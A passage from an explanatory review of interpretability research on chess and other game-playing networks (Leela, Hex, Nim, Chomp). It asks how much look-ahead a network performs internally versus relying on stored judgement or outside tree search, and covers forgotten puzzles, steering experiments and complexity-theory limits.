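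The type of move the network prefers also changes from layer to layer. In one mate-in-two position, the early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours a check, layer 12 favours a quiet rook move, and only the full network plays the winning knight sacrifice. Across ordinary positions, the middle layers' ranking of moves is almost uncorrelated with the final ranking.

### Solutions that the final layers drop

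In some puzzles, an earlier layer prefers the winning move but the full network plays something else. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles". Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the full network to play the rest of the winning line correctly once the first move had been made.

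In 87.3 per cent of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 76.9 per cent the first move is a check. In 68.3 per cent the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. Yet in 97.0 per cent of the puzzles, the network's own value output gives better winning chances after the correct move than after the move played, which helps explain why one-ply value play corrects so many of the policy's mistakes.

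Of the forgotten puzzles, 63.4 per cent are still solved after the attention step of the final layer. The network loses these solutions in its last processing step, which works on each square separately. This counts against the objection that a middle layer could pick the right move by luck because, with so many layers to choose from, one that simply ranks checks and captures highly will often pick a sacrifice.

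The researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles, with similar results. The landing square of the third move mattered most in the middle and later layers. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In one mate in two, it cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles, but probes on random networks also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

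Look-ahead therefore raises the probability of the right move in these puzzles, but not enough to make it the network's top move. Even if probing finds information in the activations and patching shows that it affects the output, that information may not determine which move the network plays.

### A preference for safe moves

To find out what overrides the solution, the researchers measured what each layer's policy tends to favour. They used handwritten evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of a player's king. For each term c they calculated

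preference = Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(now)]

where p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. A positive result for king safety means that the layer favours moves that make the player's own king safer. The early and middle layers put more weight on attacking the enemy king and creating threats. The late layers shift towards protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

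The next experiment, steering, pushed the network's activations in a direction that reduces one of these preferences. The researchers calculated the direction from ordinary positions instead of puzzles. The best result came from reducing the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the final layer. This raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles.

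Pushes in random directions did far less, so the preference for safety has a causal role. But the 71.7 per cent probably overstates how often removing that preference recovers a solution that an earlier layer had found. The same push also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was nothing to recover. A network with a weaker preference for safety will play more sacrifices whether or not it has calculated them, and this raises its puzzle score. As with the Chessformer trained on puzzle solutions, a higher puzzle score does not mean stronger play in whole games.

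### What the search would have taught

A raw network might drop these solutions because it was trained to match a search that also missed the sacrifice, since that search runs only a limited number of simulations. To check, the researchers ran the self-play search on each forgotten puzzle with the original training settings. On average, 93.1 per cent of the visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles.

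The noise and early stopping in Leela's training searches therefore cannot explain these failures. In 77.5 per cent of the puzzles, the policy read from the second-to-last layer was closer to the search target than the final policy was, so the last layer made the network imitate the search less accurately.

The researchers favour the explanation that training minimises the average loss over all positions. The same weights serve every position, and a preference for safe moves is right most of the time. If, to use illustrative numbers, this preference lowers the loss by 0.02 nats in an ordinary position but raises it by 2 nats in one where it makes the network miss a winning sacrifice, it still lowers the average loss as long as fewer than about one position in a hundred is of the second kind. A network could do better by learning when to ignore the preference, but training does little to teach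 this because such positions are rare.

The puzzles most likely never occurred in training. If one had, with 93.1 per cent of the search visits on a move to which the network gave a probability of 5.8 per cent, that move alone would have added about 2.7 nats to the loss, and training would have pushed the network strongly towards the solution. Distillation can therefore fail even when search finds the right move and the network has already computed much of the answer. The network has to learn how much weight to give its look-ahead relative to its general preferences, and it learns this from the positions that search and self-play happen to produce.

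The 93.1 per cent figure is a reconstruction of the target. Jenner and colleagues explain that this network learned from an earlier model's searches, which could have distributed their visits differently. The correct move is so far ahead that only a large difference could change the conclusion.

Search usually corrects the mistake in actual play. Leela finds the forgotten solutions given enough simulations, but it needs more simulations when its prior comes from the final layer than when it comes from the layer before. In puzzles that the raw network already solves, the final layer makes the search more efficient. Removing the final layer would therefore fix some errors but introduce others.

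### Few networks, all from one family

The causal experiments in Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* all used the same network or a lightly retrained copy of it. Their agreement confirms that the measurements are repeatable, but it is not independent evidence from three networks. Lin and colleagues add a second network of similar design from the same project. Forgotten puzzles also appear in other Leela networks, although the researchers did not repeat their causal tests on those networks.

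A network's architecture may influence where look-ahead appears. Leela's policy output scores a move from the squares it connects, which makes information about the move useful on its landing square. A convolutional network such as AlphaZero's, or a transformer that runs once for each candidate move, might spread the same calculation over many squares or store it elsewhere, and patching one square at a time could then miss it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the transformers trained on Stockfish's evaluations may also have learned look-ahead, since they resemble Leela in architecture and strength, but did not test those transformers.

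## How much search a network has to do internally

The experiments on Leela's networks found look-ahead in certain tactical positions, but they don't show how much look-ahead a network needs to play well in a single pass. There are arguments for both a little and a lot.

### Search outside the network

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when training would produce a network that itself runs a search. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how the system works internally, so good results alone aren't enough to qualify. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

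A system with a built-in search, such as MCTS, might have less to gain from training its network to search internally. If a sacrifice pays off three moves later, the tree search can find that.

By contrast, they write that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well, given reasonable limits on computation. They reason that a search has to deal with only one position at a time, and that most chess positions are new to the player. Jones later gave a similar reason for the exchange rate in Hex.

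A toy formula expresses this trade-off. P is the total amount of optimization that training supplies, in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidate policies. There are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. A network that can supply x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits to train, and the rest of P is divided among the N situations. Each situation then receives

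(P − f(x)) / N + x

The table shows the best choice of x for P = 1,000,000 and f(x) = 1,000x², two values chosen only for illustration.

| Kinds of situation, N | Bits from internal search, x | Bits from stored rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 999.8 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 97.5 |
| 50,000 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 31.6 | 0 |

In the model from Hubinger and colleagues, nearly all the optimization goes into stored rules when there are few kinds of situation, and into search when there are many. Chess is hard to place on this scale because its many positions share a great deal. A rule about knight forks helps in millions of them, so N, the number of kinds of situation, is far smaller than the number of positions. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

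The formula alone does not support their claim about internal search, because if an outside search adds s bits in every situation, the total rises by s and the best x stays the same. The claim also requires internal search to be worth less when outside search has already done similar work. That assumption is reasonable for play, though training is different. During play, if the tree search would find the winning move anyway, a network that has also found it only saves some simulations.

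### What the training target rewards

The policy network's loss compares the visit shares with the network's own probabilities, before any search has corrected them. Look-ahead inside the network therefore lowers the loss if it helps predict the visit shares, even if the search would have found the move anyway.

Suppose the search gives 90 per cent of its visits to a sacrifice. A network that relies on general patterns gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.2, so that move contributes 1.45 nats to the loss. A network that computes the follow-up gives it 0.8, which reduces the contribution to 0.20 nats. Outside search can even strengthen the incentive to compute follow-ups internally, because it shifts the training target towards moves whose purpose appears only later in the line.

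The built-in search reduces what the program needs from its network during play, but training still teaches the network to predict the search's results. When the network plays without the search, it has to rely on what it learned from that training.

The network may not learn to look ahead, even with an incentive to do so. If one position in a hundred is like the one with the sacrifice, looking ahead lowers the average loss by only about 0.012 nats. Using the same layers and weights to judge ordinary positions better might lower it more.

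Training also has to reach the algorithm through small changes to the weights, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that it can miss a good algorithm if the unfinished versions perform badly. Look-ahead along one line seems easy to reach in stages, because detecting a mate in one is already useful and detecting a mate in two is more useful. A search that branches has to generate alternatives, evaluate them and pass the results back, and these parts may be of little use until they work together.

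The fixed length of a forward pass is another reason to expect less internal search. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour rules worked out in advance, and a penalty on program length to favour search. A raw network has little running time but a lot of storage. A simple chess program that searches fits in a few kilobytes, while 191 million parameters at two bytes each take about 380 megabytes.

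Hubinger and colleagues claimed that built-in search might reduce the benefit of learning to look ahead. It doesn't remove the benefit entirely, because Leela's network learned some look-ahead even though a search outside the network guided the games it learned from. Testing whether built-in search reduces the benefit would take two networks of the same design, one trained on search results and the other on games it plays without search, followed by the same patching experiments on both.

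### Playing strength and stored judgement

An endgame tablebase plays perfectly without searching at all, so a high rating does not show that a network searches internally.

Jones found that in Hex, ten times as much training compute let a player reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search. The extra training could have improved the network's stored judgement or its internal look-ahead, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

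Stored judgement consists of rules that apply to many positions, such as "a knight on this square is strong when no pawn can drive it away". These rules can be very detailed, and they can include how a tactic usually turns out, without the network having to compute its moves.

A network's rating is more informative when we also know the limit on how much the network can store. If a small network and a large one solve the same long tactics, but the large one judges quiet positions better, the tactics probably depend on a compact procedure and the judgement on stored detail. Comparing only their overall ratings would hide this difference.

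### What fits into one forward pass

Monroe and colleagues report that one pass through the largest Chessformer takes 7.6 billion arithmetic operations. A 400-simulation search with this network takes roughly 400 passes, or about 3 trillion operations.

The search can also carry out a much longer chain of dependent steps than one pass through the network. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, each of which depends on the output of the one before. Running 400 simulations one after another can chain up to 6,000 layers, because each simulation's result affects where the next one goes.

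A single pass therefore cannot reproduce such a search step by step. But it only has to predict each move's share of the visits, and many of the simulations merely confirm that the leading move is still best. A network that evaluates the resulting positions well can skip most of this work.

The total amount of arithmetic does not rule out an internal search whose evaluations take less computation. One pass through the two-layer Hex network in Jones's experiment takes about 500,000 operations, so the Chessformer's 7.6 billion operations would be enough for about 15,000 passes. An internal search is hard because the network has to fit it into a short series of layers, using weights that were fixed in training.

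Each of the network's 15 layers can advance several lines of play at once, so the number of layers does not tell us how many moves ahead the network can look. A layer updates all 64 squares at the same time, and its 24 attention heads can carry different information between squares. One head could follow knight moves while another follows rook moves. The heads that Jenner and colleagues associate with piece movements are spread fairly evenly through the network, with no layer reserved for the first move or the second.

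Processing one move may also take several layers, because the network might have to find where a piece can go, check what attacks that square, and then combine the two. Jenner and colleagues mention earlier evidence that networks of this general type tend to add up the results of many short calculations. In that case, few calculations would use all 15 layers.

A network can sometimes cover many moves in a few layers. Suppose its first layer works out which squares a knight can reach in one move from each square. The second layer can combine those results to cover two moves, the third can cover four, and the fourth can cover eight. This doubling works because the rest of the board stays the same. In a real game, captures and replies keep changing the board, so the network would need separate results for many possible boards.

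The network's memory also gives a rough limit on how many positions it can store at once. Between layers, this Leela network passes on 768 numbers for each square, or 49,152 in total. A plain description of where the pieces stand takes 12 ones and zeros per square, or 768 for the board. If each number held one of these digits, there would be room for 64 boards and nothing else. The network could hold more than this, because a number can hold more than one digit and the positions in a line differ on only a few squares. Still, a full copy of a tree with hundreds of positions is unlikely to fit alongside everything else the network has to represent.

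Given these figures, a single forward pass could easily examine a few short lines of play, but it is unlikely to contain a search as broad as the one that trained the network.

### What complexity theory implies

Complexity theory studies how the computation a problem requires grows with the problem's size. To apply it to board games, mathematicians extend the rules to boards of n by n squares and ask how hard it is to determine the winner from an arbitrary position.

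Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that Hex is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its cube. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. In the same year, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that generalised chess is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under rules that forbid only the immediate repetition of a position.

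A polynomial-time method is one whose running time is limited by a fixed power of n. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no such method, and because generalised chess and this version of Go are complete for EXPTIME, they have none either. Hex is widely believed to have none, but this is unproven.

Suppose each board size n has its own network, whose size is polynomial in n and whose value output always identifies the winner. A forward pass then takes polynomial time. If a polynomial-time procedure could also produce the weights for each board size, the game could be solved in polynomial time. This is impossible for generalised chess and Go, and impossible for Hex unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time.

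However, training could run for exponential time and produce a different set of weights for each board size. Most complexity theorists expect that small networks could not solve these games even with weights found this way, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, the size of a network that plays perfectly must grow faster than any fixed power of n.

Adding a moderate search doesn't change this conclusion. If both the network and the number of simulations grow polynomially, the whole program still runs in polynomial time. The hardness results therefore apply equally to a raw network and to the same network with a 400-simulation search, so they cannot explain why the search makes it stronger.

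The hardness results also concern perfect play from every position, including positions that no sensible game would reach. Determining the winner from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, but without a swap rule, the first player can win from the empty board, whatever its size. (An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy.)

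These results don't settle how much search a network must do internally on one fixed board. Chess on the standard board has a finite number of positions, so a table could in principle list the best move in each. The table would be impossibly large, but its size would be constant, and theorems about growth with board size don't show how much smaller a network could be. On the 9 by 9 Hex board, a two-layer network with a 64-simulation search matched perfect play.

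### Nim, a game with a simple rule

AlphaZero-style networks have struggled to learn Nim, even though it is far easier than any of these games for a computer that knows the right rule. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning rule uses the exclusive-or of the heap sizes, which is found by writing the sizes in binary and checking whether each column contains an odd number of ones.

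| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A position is lost for the player to move if every column has an even number of ones. Here the last column has an odd number, so the player to move can win. The only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 2, which makes every column even. Any reply changes one heap and makes some column odd, and the first player can then always make every column even again. The columns are also even when the board is empty, so the first player takes the last counter by continuing this way.

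The rule for Nim requires no look-ahead, but it depends on every heap, so partial patterns are misleading. If every heap contains one counter, the player to move wins only when the number of heaps is odd, so a player who overlooks one heap cannot tell who will win. *Impartial Games* contrasts this with chess and Go, where the visible part of a partly covered board usually gives some idea of who is ahead.

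The study trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap board adds a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board adds another of 13. The study used an LSTM, a network that reads the board one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read, because in theory an LSTM can compute exactly whether a count is odd or even.

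| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Accuracy of the value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | above 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | near 50% |

The policy network clearly beat random choice with five heaps, but with seven it picked winning moves hardly more often than chance. Even with seven heaps, the program's ratings against its earlier versions rose until about 420 training iterations and then levelled off, so it had learned to beat those versions without learning the rule.

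Even the 90 per cent for five heaps is weaker evidence of learning than it appears. By the exclusive-or rule, the player to move wins in 3,456 of the 3,840 positions, so a network that always predicted a win would also score 90 per cent. With seven heaps, that prediction would be right in about 94 per cent of all positions. The network may have done worse than that because it learned from games between weak players, in which the player to move wins only about half the time. Its value estimates for moves from the starting position were close to zero, and the sign of such an estimate is almost random.

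Outside search did not always correct the network's mistakes. In the five-heap position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, the winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap. The policy network gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight, and only about nine of more than four million simulations went to the winning move. The entire game has 3,840 positions, so a program working backwards from the empty board could have solved it almost immediately.

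In the first of two control experiments to locate the difficulty, the researchers replaced the network with a table that stored a separate policy and value for each position. After the same training on five heaps, the table's policy was about 80 per cent accurate, roughly twice as accurate as the network's. A table cannot search, so the gain came entirely from storing the results of outside search. The search targets were evidently good enough to learn from with five heaps, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were with seven.

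In the second control, each player owned some of the heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which makes a player's moves last as long as possible. With the same kind of network and the same starting heaps, the program learned this within ten training iterations. *Impartial Games* concludes that the main obstacle in ordinary Nim is learning to distinguish odd from even across the whole board.

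The researchers found a milder version of this weakness in a chess endgame they built, where the remaining pawn moves work much like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy network gave a 50.4 per cent probability to a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one. Its value output put White's chances at 90.3 per cent after the winning move, and a search of a few nodes corrected the choice.

### Computing the rule and learning it

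In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) asked whether a network of fixed depth can represent the Nim rule at all. His proof uses positions with one heap of two counters and many heaps of zero or one. The only winning move is to take one counter from the heap of two if the number of heaps of one is odd, and both counters if it is even. A network that always finds the winning move must therefore compute whether that number is odd or even.

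Riis proves that a restricted type of network cannot do this on boards of every size if its depth stays fixed and its size grows only polynomially with the board. In these networks, a limited number of active inputs is always enough to switch a unit on, however many inputs it has. Such units can detect small combinations but cannot count a large number of inputs exactly. These networks fall within AC⁰, the class of shallow circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates, which provably cannot determine whether the number of active inputs is odd or even for inputs of every length.

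The limit disappears if units can count their active inputs. For n inputs, the first unit switches on when at least one input is active, the second when at least two are, and so on. A second step adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. With three active inputs this gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The calculation takes two steps, whatever the length of the input. Shallow circuits with counting units belong to a larger class called TC⁰, and Riis notes that his theorem does not cover them or ordinary networks with unrestricted weights.

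Riis's theorem doesn't explain the earlier experiments either. An LSTM can read the heaps one after another and update a running exclusive-or, and Riis describes a recurrent construction of this kind. The network in *Impartial Games* was of a type that can represent the rule, but it did not learn the rule in training. In Nim, the network failed to learn a short calculation that involves no future moves, so a raw network's mistakes do not show that its game requires internal search.

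Riis also shows how repeated play can supply computation that a shallow network lacks. Suppose both players always take one counter from the leftmost heap that still has any. From heaps of 3, 4 and 6, the game lasts 13 moves, so the first player takes the last counter. Knowing who won therefore tells us that the total is odd, which gives the last binary digit of the exclusive-or. Playouts with other simple policies give the remaining digits. The sequence of steps computes an answer that no single step could, and MCTS gains depth in a similar way by calling its network many times.

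Extra information in the input can also shorten the calculation. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which are balanced, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. This changes only the column of ones. A network that also receives the previous position can find the changed column by comparing the two positions, then restore the balance without adding up the whole board. In a supervised test with 20 heaps and a million examples, a network given both positions learned to do this, while one given only the current position did poorly.

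*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, by Kong, Ram and Yu, reports that AlphaZero became strong at Connect Four and Chomp but did not play either perfectly. In Chomp, players bite pieces off a chocolate bar and try not to take the poisoned corner. Adding earlier positions to the input was not enough by itself to make AlphaZero's Chomp play perfect. Training the policy on perfect moves as well as search results helped much more. It led to full games without mistakes on a 10 by 11 Chomp board, though not on a 9 by 10 board or in Connect Four. At least some of the errors therefore came from the training signal.

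### Different predictions

Stored judgement, short look-ahead and general search can all produce good moves in familiar positions. Their results should differ when the position is unfamiliar, the network has more layers or the forced line is longer.

| Change | Mostly stored judgement | Short look-ahead | General search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar positions | Even short wins suffer if the arrangement of pieces is new | Short wins survive, but longer ones suffer | Both survive if the network can evaluate the final positions |
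| More layers, same number of parameters | Little gain once the network can recognise the patterns | The longest line it can follow grows | It can follow longer lines and compare more of them |
| Longer forced lines | Accuracy depends on how common the pattern is | Accuracy falls once the line exceeds its range | Accuracy falls as the number of replies to check grows |

An unfamiliar position can show whether a network computes the line or relies on a pattern only if the tactic is unfamiliar too. A good test would use positions where following a common pattern is a mistake, such as a familiar sacrifice that fails because of one distant defender. A network should play the sacrifice if it relies on the pattern and avoid it if it computes the line.

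Extra layers can improve pattern recognition as well as look-ahead, so a higher overall rating would not show which one had improved. Measuring which positions the deeper network newly solves would be more informative. If the gains come from look-ahead, they should be concentrated in lines just beyond the shallower network's range, whereas gains from stored judgement should depend more on the similarity between positions than on the length of the line. If the designer lets the network run the same layers several times, a network that has learned a general search should keep improving with the extra rounds, much as MCTS improves with more simulations, while one that relies on a fixed stock of patterns should gain little.

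The decline in accuracy on longer mates fits all three explanations. An experiment could distinguish them by comparing mates of equal length, some with only one legal reply at each turn and others with several. A network that follows one line should do much better when every reply is forced, while one that searches more generally should handle some branching before its accuracy falls. Testing for stored judgement would also require matching the two groups for how often similar mating patterns appeared in training.
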